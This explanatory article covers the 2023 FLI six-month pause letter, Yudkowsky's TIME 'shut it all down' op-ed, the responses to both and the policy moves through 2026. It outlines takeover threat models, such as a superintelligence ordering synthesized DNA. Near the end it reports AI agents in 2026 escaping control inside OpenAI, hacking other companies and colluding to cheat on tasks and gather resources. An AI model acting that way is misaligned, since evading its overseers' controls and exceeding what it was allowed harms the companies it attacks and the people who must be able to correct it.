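# The 2023 Six-Month AI Pause Letter and Yudkowsky's "Shut It All Down" Op-Ed

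## March 2023: what the open letter asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 29 March the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that he would not sign it, because it understated the danger and only an indefinite, worldwide shutdown would be enough.

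GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and writes text in reply to requests. OpenAI had released it about a week before the letter's date. It could explain mathematical ideas and, in OpenAI's own test, pass a simulated bar exam, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023).

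Building such a model takes a training run, a computation that occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The amount of computation, or compute, roughly tracks how capable the finished model will be. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Superintelligence, which did not exist in 2023, means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. The alignment problem looks most serious for such a system because people might be unable to correct it if its aims went wrong.

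FLI was founded in 2014 and works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Yudkowsky had been writing about alignment for about two decades, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

### The text of the letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is about a page and a half long. FLI staff wrote it after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

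"Pause Giant AI Experiments" opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and that labs are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems nobody can understand, predict or reliably control. It then asks whether people should let machines fill the channels of public information with propaganda and falsehood, automate every job, including satisfying ones, build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. It leaves all four questions open, insisting only that "unelected tech leaders" must not be the ones to decide. AI in 2023 could already contribute to the first two problems, while the last two questions concern systems that did not yet exist. FLI later ran into a good deal of trouble for putting all four in one paragraph without ranking them.

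The letter based its timing on a recent OpenAI statement, which said that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of the compute they use. FLI answered, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter asks every AI lab to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". It says the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs cannot arrange the pause quickly. The letter proposes no other means of enforcement. It does not explain how anyone would verify that a lab had stopped, or what a government should do about a country that refused.

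During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Most AI research would carry on, with a shift of effort towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. In parallel, developers would work with policymakers on seven pieces of governance:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of compute
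- watermarking and similar methods for telling real material from synthetic and for tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy"

The letter ends hopefully, arguing that humanity, having built powerful AI, can now enjoy an "AI summer", a long period of using existing systems while society adapts. A footnote lists examples to show that societies can hold a technology back: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics.

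### What FLI specified afterwards

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" does not specify how to measure power, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, complained that nobody could tell what it covered. In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed compute as a proxy, so that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It did not name the threshold, which would have been difficult because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments published on 12 April, relies on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about eight times the compute of the next largest model. If that estimate was right, very few organisations were close to GPT-4's level of compute, which fits FLI's remark that its request concerned "a very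 small pool of actors".

The paper also turns the letter's governance list into recommendations that a ministry could act on:

- Accredited outside auditors should test powerful general-purpose models, including for use as weapons, and certify them before release.
- Governments should make access to large amounts of compute conditional on a risk assessment. They would monitor data centres, oblige cloud companies to check who their customers are, and regulate chips so that the firmware can alert a regulator to an unauthorised training run.
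- Each country should set up an AI agency with powers of enforcement, and an international body should eventually coordinate them.
- Developers of general-purpose systems should be strictly liable, so that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- Developers should watermark their models, which would help them act against leaks. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked the month before.
- Governments should spend far more on safety research. The paper cites a figure from TIME, probably on the low side, of about 100 full-time researchers worldwide, against nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022.
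- Standards and laws should let people know when content is synthetic and when they are talking to a chatbot.

The second recommendation matters most. It supplies the means of verification that the letter lacks and treats the large training run as the point of control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, defended that choice on the grounds that training a big model is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, while a small group acting alone can do almost everything people do with a finished model.

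### When would the pause end?

The letter asks for a pause of at least six months. It sets a separate condition for resuming, which is that the new protocols must ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote claims "ample legal precedent" for this and gives one example, the OECD's AI principles, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That test is much weaker than the letter's, which is the standard for a criminal conviction, because it leaves room for a risk that a sensible person would accept.

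In its April paper, FLI described its request as a pause "until they have protocols in place" that meet the strict standard. But in the conclusion it referred to "a six month window", conceded that governments might not manage all the recommendations in that time, and defended the pause as a way to "hold the moving target still".

Supporters who spoke to the press mostly described the pause as a breathing space. In the World Economic Forum's *What the letter demanding to pause giant AI experiments is really about*, Russell said that technology was moving fast and governments slowly, so a pause was needed so that "regulation can catch up". A pause for that purpose would naturally end after some months or a few years, but under the strict reading it might have no natural end, because in 2023 nobody knew how to show that a system much more capable than GPT-4 would be safe.

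Readers of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, noticed this while deciding whether to sign. In the thread *FLI open letter*, one commenter doubted that any audit or protocol could prove future AI safe to that standard. If the pause happened and the companies then announced protocols that they said met the test, the commenter argued, a signatory who objected would have to explain having signed a letter that seemed to promise such protocols within six months. Another reader pointed to the words "at least" and replied that someone who thinks no such protocols exist could still sign, since the letter "can be interpreted as supporting an indefinite pause". The first commenter conceded the point but, after sleeping on it, still did not sign, mainly out of distrust of what governments would do with the power.

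Mowshowitz reached a similar view from another sentence in the letter, that labs should develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". He thought this burden of proof was "not so far from a de facto ban" and that no technology with wide social effects could meet it. He wrote that anyone who wanted a ban should ask for one openly. He was still glad of the letter, although he expected a six-month pause to have almost no effect on the pace of progress. He valued the pause as practice, because labs that had coordinated on something small might later manage something harder.

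The strict reading fits the letter's wording better. But in the FAQ, FLI describes its "central hope" as the companies using the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely, which suggests it expected training to resume. Both groups of supporters could back the letter because they didn't have to choose between the two readings.

### The signatures

FLI's page showed 31,810 signatures in August 2026. Most date from the first weeks, since a PDF that FLI made on 5 May 2023 already showed 27,565. The list begins with Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Also near the top are Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang, and the physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who both won Nobel Prizes in 2024. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed, as did Nate Soares, the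 executive director of Yudkowsky's institute.

Nobody from OpenAI signed the letter, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March, after somebody shared the embargoed text on social media. The form accepted names without checking them, and impostors signed as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told Pirate Wires that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that FLI had removed them. FLI then stopped displaying new names until it had verified them, but the first news coverage of the letter was partly about the fake signatures.

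Some of the real signatories were lukewarm too. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed and then wrote on Twitter that he didn't think a six-month pause was "the best idea".

### Objections, and FLI's replies

The letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticized the letter in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that the harms of AI are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations", and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarking, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Fox Business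 quoted that passage in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

Bender wrote on Twitter that the risks in their paper were about concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems, and "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". Gebru found it ironic that FLI wanted to pause systems beyond GPT-4 but proposed so little about GPT-4 itself. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

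Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that a citation meant only that the person cited supported that sentence. The FAQ lists discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers as deep concerns, points to FLI's support for the EU's AI Act, and calls the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". This is a fair statement of FLI's views, and the listed governance measures would have helped with several of the harms Bender named. Gebru's point still holds, though, because the pause, the only thing FLI wanted immediately, would have left every system already in use unchanged.

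Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind these models), had the opposite complaint, that FLI was asking for too much. In April he and LeCun recorded a conversation, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. Ng argued that a model better than GPT-4 would improve applications in education and health care, and that a pause would delay those improvements. He also argued that competing labs and countries would not slow down because someone asked, and that the only thing worse would be governments passing laws to make them. LeCun saw in the letter "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted to regulate products but not research and development, and he thought it premature to design safety measures for a kind of system nobody could yet describe: "how can you design safe jet engines if you haven't invented the airplane yet?"

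LeCun's rule fits his target badly. A little later in the same conversation, he insisted that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was "product development" and no longer research, which would make it fair to regulate under his own rule. His remaining disagreement with FLI was about when to intervene. He would act once a small-scale deployment had revealed real harm, while FLI wanted to act before training.

Whether waiting is safe depends on whether the harm can be undone afterwards. The same question underlay a disagreement over whether the 1975 Asilomar conference was a precedent for the pause. FLI's FAQ compares the pause to the conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Ng thought Asilomar was right for biology, because no government can recall an escaped pathogen. But governments can order companies to shut down their servers, and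 he considered an AI that outwits everyone trying to stop it implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". His argument depends on that forecast, which FLI did not share. FLI assumed that AI could match the best people at almost any task, and would do so sooner than many had expected.

Altman's response was milder. At an MIT event on 13 April, he agreed with "parts of the thrust" of the letter but said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", Business Insider reported. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* includes two examples he gave. First, an earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said. Second, OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues "totally left out of the letter". In late March, for instance, it had released a plug-in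 that let GPT-4 browse the internet.

Altman had an obvious interest, but the criticism is a good one. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, also worried more about plug-ins than about the next training run. A limit on training compute does not restrict what a company adds to a model it already has. And if OpenAI, the leading lab, had no larger run under way or planned for some time, a six-month pause would have had very little effect on it.

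Other critics thought the pause would put OpenAI at too great a disadvantage. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis observed that pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI and give other companies, many of which employed signatories, time to catch up. A commenter on LessWrong argued that this would also make AI less safe, because a lab with a comfortable lead can slow down later, when it matters, while several labs in a close race cannot. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, warned about China, as Fortune reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023).

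Tegmark dismissed the idea that Musk was using the letter to slow a competitor. He told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting it and said, "This is not about one company." The FAQ addresses the broader worry that rivals would catch up during a pause. It replies that nobody wins by developing systems they may be unable to control, and that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". The second point holds only if the pause lasts about six months. Under the strict standard for resuming, it could last for years, which would give rivals outside the agreement time to catch up. A long pause would therefore have to bind everyone, including other countries, but the letter's only provision for this is one sentence about a government moratorium.

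## 29 March 2023: why Yudkowsky called for a shutdown instead

Yudkowsky responded to the letter in TIME on 29 March. He began by saying that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he objected that the letter understated the danger and its proposal didn't go far enough.

The letter had listed loss of control as one of four worries, alongside propaganda and lost jobs. Yudkowsky wrote almost entirely about extinction. He digressed once, to discuss consciousness. He thought current models were probably only imitating talk of self-awareness, but that nobody could be sure, and that people who don't know whether they are creating a conscious being should stop. He added that the danger to humanity doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

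### The argument

The op-ed doesn't number its premises, but the argument needs seven:

1. The threshold that matters is AI smarter than people, not "human-competitive" AI. Nobody can calculate in advance when a training run will cross it, and a lab might cross it without noticing. In a six-minute talk later that year, published as *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he guessed that it would take between zero and two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, the network design behind GPT-4.
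2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people. He thought this was possible in principle. But current models are enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can read, and in the talk he argued that rewarding a model for answers people like does not give it good aims that last once it is smarter than its trainers. An AI that doesn't care about people could kill them without hating them, simply by using their atoms for something else.
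3. A superintelligence opposed to humanity wins. He compared the contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a top chess program. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves, but anyone can predict the winner. As one possible route, he suggested that an AI could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and so start building artificial life.
4. A failed first attempt leaves no second. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but this failure would kill the engineers and everyone else.
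5. Safety could take 30 years or more. AI research needed over 60 years to reach the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it doesn't kill everyone.
6. No lab has a workable plan. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, which he thought should make any sensible person panic. DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.
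7. No lab can stop alone. Many researchers expected a catastrophe, he wrote, but also expected others to carry on if they quit, so they kept working. He wanted the rest of humanity to step in and solve this problem for them.

The fifth premise is the main argument against a six-month pause. If the research needs decades, the labs will be about as unready after six months as before, and by the sixth premise they have no plan to carry out in the meantime. This holds even if a reader doubts that a superintelligence would always win, or thinks extinction fairly unlikely. Such a reader could still want a pause so that regulators can catch up, as Russell did, but shouldn't expect it to make superintelligence safe.

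Yudkowsky's estimate of 30 years is poorly supported, because the time it took to build AI is a poor guide to the time needed to make it safe. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the work would take three years, which is still much longer than the six-month pause he objected to.

On the strict reading of the letter's condition for resuming, the labs might also have had to wait decades. The two proposed stops would then be similar in length and differ mainly in who must stop and what happens to anyone who refuses. Yudkowsky, like most of the press, read the letter as a call for a six-month pause.

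The chess comparison in the third premise is weaker than it looks, because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and money. Some readers objected that an AI would have to overcome this advantage first. Others thought Yudkowsky had underestimated how hard it is to design working proteins. He had an answer to the second objection in the TED talk, where he told the audience they didn't need to believe his "exact predictions of exact disasters", only to expect things to go badly on the first critical try, because an AI smart enough to be dangerous would differ in important ways from the weaker systems people had tested their methods on. He and Nate Soares later expanded the argument into a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.

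### How certain was he?

Yudkowsky gave no probability of extinction in the op-ed, but he was clearly close to certain that building superhuman AI "under present conditions" would cause it. He called extinction "the most likely result" and "the obvious thing that would happen". He thought humanity could survive building something smarter than itself with enough preparation, new scientific insights, and probably a kind of AI that people could understand.

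He also didn't claim that GPT-4 was about to kill anyone. In an interview recorded the next day, he said that neither he nor the letter's signatories thought existing systems were that dangerous, and that GPT-5 probably wouldn't destroy the world. He still wanted a halt because nobody could forecast how capable the next model would be, and because stopping would become harder, politically and technically, once companies had built GPT-4's successors into everything.

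Yudkowsky wrote as though many insiders agreed with him. The most personal passage quotes an email his partner sent on 16 March, the day she saw GPT-4's test scores and her daughter Nina lost a tooth. "It's all going too fast," she wrote. Yudkowsky argued that when "the insider conversation" is about grief that a child won't grow up, it is too late for political manoeuvring over a six-month moratorium. A reader sympathetic to work on AI risk objected that the email came from one insider's family, at the pessimistic extreme of the field, and that the public could easily think the whole field felt the same way. The objection is fair, although many researchers did consider extinction a serious possibility and most of the public didn't know that.

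### What he wanted governments to do

The policy takes up only a few paragraphs near the end:

- Governments would impose an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- They would shut down all the large GPU clusters, the groups of linked AI chips on which companies train the most powerful models.
- They would cap the compute that anyone may use to train an AI system and lower the cap over the years. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so under a fixed cap models would go on improving, only more slowly.
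- They would track every GPU sold.
- They would immediately make multinational agreements to keep the banned work from moving to another country.
- If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, they would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and would fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium.
- They would state openly that preventing extinction by AI comes before preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

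He argued that if the United States adopted the policy first, China would need to see that the US was not seeking an advantage. He wanted nobody to present the policy as a contest between nations, because he believed an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it.

Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. It would not be allowed to learn from internet text or reach the level of talking or planning, and he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the treaty. The op-ed doesn't explain why he singled out biology, but in the interview he said he had human intelligence enhancement in mind. He didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, and he thought making people smarter had a realistic chance of going well, unlike making a very smart AI.

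FLI's April paper for governments also targets large training runs and the hardware behind them, but under its proposals a company could train a large model after a risk assessment, whereas Yudkowsky would let nobody do so. He also said what to do about a country that refuses to comply, which the letter had left open. But he gave no figure for the compute cap and no test for when the moratorium could end.

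### The White House and the press

The op-ed came up at the White House within a day. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), on 30 March a reporter first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way.

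The reporter was Peter Doocy of Fox News, according to the network's *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. He then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". The room laughed. Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre called his delivery "quite something", returned to the comprehensive process and thanked him for the drama. Neither mentioned a treaty or airstrikes, and she never said whether she thought extinction was possible.

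Journalists who covered the op-ed focused on the airstrikes. Futurism described a call to "militantly put an end" to AI, though its writer conceded that Yudkowsky's opinion "may be worth a listen". Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was much more hostile. It reported that he wanted to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". It argued that if the United States or China bombed a data centre in the other country, war would follow, "full stop", and that Yudkowsky was asking leaders to fear a hypothetical danger more than weapons whose effects everyone knew.

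Vice also objected that the AI systems of 2023 had no independent mind. This misses Yudkowsky's argument, which concerned later systems and didn't require them to be conscious. The objection about war is serious, and he spent much of the next two days on it.

### The addenda of 30 and 31 March

Yudkowsky published two clarifications on Twitter. In the first, he answered people who accused him of calling for violence. He wrote that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. He argued that people who break a law can go to jail, that the police may shoot those who try to escape, and that a treaty meant to work may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said he had stated these consequences so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty wasn't worth it.

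Yudkowsky then distinguished lawful from unlawful force. In ordinary speech, he said, someone who rejects violence isn't rejecting police or taxes. He added that the distinction matters even though it doesn't always match right and wrong. For example, he opposed bad housing rules but also opposed shooting a city councillor who enforces them. When the TED host later asked whether any measure was justified to prevent extinction, he replied that preventing it required states and international agreements, and that violence by individuals would not work.

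This is a good answer to the charge that he was inciting attacks on AI researchers. It is a weaker defense of the airstrike, because he hadn't explained why it would be lawful to bomb a country that never signed the treaty.

On 31 March he clarified the nuclear passage, writing that he had not proposed nuclear strikes and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He meant that the allies should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return. The op-ed supports him, and Vice's account of nuclear threats was wrong. But the op-ed also ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing "a full nuclear exchange", which was likely to mislead people who read it quickly.

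Yudkowsky also argued for announcing the policy in advance. Suppose the United States, Britain and China believed that a large training run might kill their entire populations, and Russia started building a GPU farm. The three countries would attack the farm even if they expected retaliation. If Russia didn't know this beforehand, it might build the farm in the belief that they would back down. Yudkowsky added that this argument holds even if the three countries are mistaken about AI, because Russia has to respond to what they believe.

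Yudkowsky agreed with critics that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and he called it "extraordinary" to declare an intention to strike a country that hadn't signed. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. Without that strike, he thought, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. He wrote that the plan would be hopeless if every country had to join voluntarily.

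Yudkowsky also didn't expect anyone to adopt his proposal. He had spent twenty years trying to create better options, and now expected everyone to die. At TED he repeated the proposal, including the strike on a non-signatory country, and again said he didn't expect it to happen.

### Could the strike clause work?

One reader, replying to a copy of TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that included the addenda, knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-signatory unless that country attacks first, as in NATO's collective defence. The reader argued that Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor was no precedent, because it broke international law and no treaty had approved it. The reader thought Israel had been right to attack, but saw a large difference between one such decision and a standing agreement to bomb anyone who builds a certain kind of facility. Governments never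 signed such an agreement against nuclear weapons, which still spread less than many experts had feared.

In 1981, Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Osirak strike therefore shows that a state will sometimes bomb a facility it considers intolerable, but not that any state would bomb one in Russia or China.

Another critic asked readers to imagine the positions reversed, with China demanding that the United States dismantle OpenAI within six months or see its data centres bombed. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite further demands. It would probably hide the data centres and speed up its AI research, so the threat would raise the risk of war without reducing the risk from AI.

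Yudkowsky instead imagined a broad coalition facing one holdout, which could expect to lose much more by refusing. But the coalition in his example already includes both the United States and China. If either stayed out, it would become the target, and Vice's warning about war would apply in full. So his plan depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which the threat of airstrikes can't bring about. Once the two had agreed, they could probably stop most other countries by cutting off their chip supply.

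### Would the op-ed alienate people?

Some of the most worried reactions came from people who already took AI risk seriously. They feared that the proposal would fail, damage their credibility with people who wanted both safety and the benefits of AI, and lead governments to dismiss more moderate ideas too. One forum commenter reported that people at a leading AI lab thought Yudkowsky came across as an "unhinged lunatic". Even a supporter of the treaty would have kept the demand for a ban but cut the two most quoted sentences, on airstrikes and nuclear risk.

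Yudkowsky had heard the opposite about the general public. In the op-ed, he writes that friends who told people outside the industry about the extinction risk kept hearing "maybe we should not build AGI, then" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a person). In the interview, he said he had long assumed a halt had no popular support and now suspected he had been wrong, so he decided to say plainly what he thought a sane world would do.

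There was little evidence either way in those first days. One reader sent the op-ed to four friends with no connection to AI. One of them couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but was willing to trust the experts' concern and slow development drastically. Another favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought and thought its argument had gaps. At the White House, the op-ed drew laughter while the letter received a polite answer, although Jean-Pierre offered the same "comprehensive process" in reply to both.

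Yudkowsky's defenders admired him for saying openly what enforcing his policy could require. Any binding treaty needs some response to a country that defies it, and people can only judge whether that response is acceptable if somebody states it. But the op-ed goes straight from tracking GPUs to the most extreme measure, bombing a data centre, and leaves out the milder ones that governments would try first. He mentioned sanctions only in the addendum of 30 March.

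## 2023 to 2026: how both demands changed

No lab paused in 2023, and no government forced one to. FLI later stopped asking for a six-month pause and called for a prohibition with no end date, while researchers at Yudkowsky's institute expanded the few paragraphs of policy in his op-ed into a draft treaty. In 2026 the heads of several leading labs agreed that AI was advancing too fast, but they wanted a much smaller slowdown than FLI had sought in 2023.

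### What happened to the pause

A six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have ended on 22 September 2023. By then Google was training Gemini, its next large model. It presented the largest version in December, and Epoch AI estimates that training this version took more compute than training GPT-4. Google was therefore probably doing what FLI had asked labs not to do.

Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, though these probably took less compute than GPT-4. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month. OpenAI may have stayed within the letter's limit without trying to, since Altman had said in April that it wasn't training GPT-5.

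By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that each took over 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. GPT-4, the first model above that threshold, took roughly twice that many. A few of the 30 may therefore have used slightly less compute than GPT-4, but the largest used more than ten times as much.

Tegmark told The Guardian in September 2023 that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping, since no company could leave the race on its own. Yudkowsky had made the same point in the op-ed.

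FLI had more success with the governance it had wanted alongside the pause. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models, and the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Under the Act, a company whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must normally test it for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. This threshold is close to GPT-4's level, where FLI had also set its limit, but the Act lets companies exceed it if they meet these requirements.

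Governments adopted none of Yudkowsky's policy. The closest measure is the American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began before the op-ed. But the restriction is meant to keep the United States ahead, and Yudkowsky had asked governments not to treat AI as a contest between nations.

### FLI: from a pause to a prohibition

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a different non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Altman, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. None of the three executives' companies had paused AI training. LeCun publicly disagreed with the statement.

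The statement contains no policy, so people on both sides of the pause debate could sign it. MIRI's staff have since used it to argue for government action. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists. They conclude that governments should respond quickly and aggressively to research likely to cause human extinction. But many signatories think extinction is possible without thinking it likely, and signing the statement doesn't commit them to MIRI's conclusion.

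FLI made a new demand in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI's page showed 134,015 signatures in August 2026, over four times as many as the pause letter had. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed both documents. Hinton, who had not signed the letter, signed the statement, but the heads of the large labs did not.

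The pause would have stopped every training run above a certain size, while the prohibition would let labs keep building bigger models as long as these fell short of superintelligence. The prohibition also has a clearer condition for ending. In 2023, one LessWrong reader feared that a company could announce that its own protocols made AI safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Under the prohibition, a company could not declare the required scientific consensus by itself, and the public could still refuse superintelligence after experts had approved it.

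The prohibition could last for decades, so its length is closer to that of Yudkowsky's shutdown than to that of the pause. But Yudkowsky also wanted governments to close existing large GPU clusters, which FLI did not ask for. FLI again left out enforcement. This omission matters because nobody can calculate in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a government enforcing the prohibition would have to set a limit well short of superintelligence, probably on compute. Many of the signatories might not agree to such a limit.

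### Yudkowsky: from an op-ed to a treaty

A year before the op-ed, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky also wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". By September 2025 he was promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the general public. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

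In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares kept the op-ed's main claim that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Their policy proposals are in some ways stricter than the op-ed's. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI methods should be illegal.

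They also kept the airstrike, but added steps before it. The countries in the agreement would explain that a planned data centre frightened them, ask its owner not to build it, and warn that they would otherwise destroy it by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional bombing.

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would work roughly as follows:

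- The United States and China would lead the coalition.
- Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, and monitor those above 10²².
- Owners of more than about 16 top chips of the H100 type would have to move them into facilities that inspectors could check.
- Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.
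- Against a country that broke the rules, members could begin with measures such as trade restrictions and go as far as military strikes on AI hardware. This would apply to countries outside the treaty too.

The treaty is milder than the op-ed in one important respect, because it would let people keep using existing AI systems on monitored chips, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted to shut the large clusters down. The treaty's ban on research was not in the op-ed, which proposed lowering the compute cap as training methods improved. That cap is hard to keep low enough if researchers can keep finding ways around it.

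Scher and colleagues also start with an agreement between the United States and China, which the op-ed's plan depended on. They don't solve the legal problem of bombing a country that never signed the treaty, and they admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Yudkowsky and colleagues marked the book's anniversary on 16 September 2026 with a post called *One Year Closer*, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Much of it is about that summer. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and by July they were hacking other companies. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and get resources, chose leaders, and sometimes sacrificed themselves for the group.

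In the op-ed, Yudkowsky had relied on analogies and hypothetical systems. He could now point to agents that ignored what their makers intended and got past their makers' controls. These events support his claim that nobody knows how to give AI reliable aims. They are much weaker evidence for his claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, because people stopped these agents and the damage was small.

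### The lab employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, about a week after the public learned that an OpenAI model had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that labs could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a point Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

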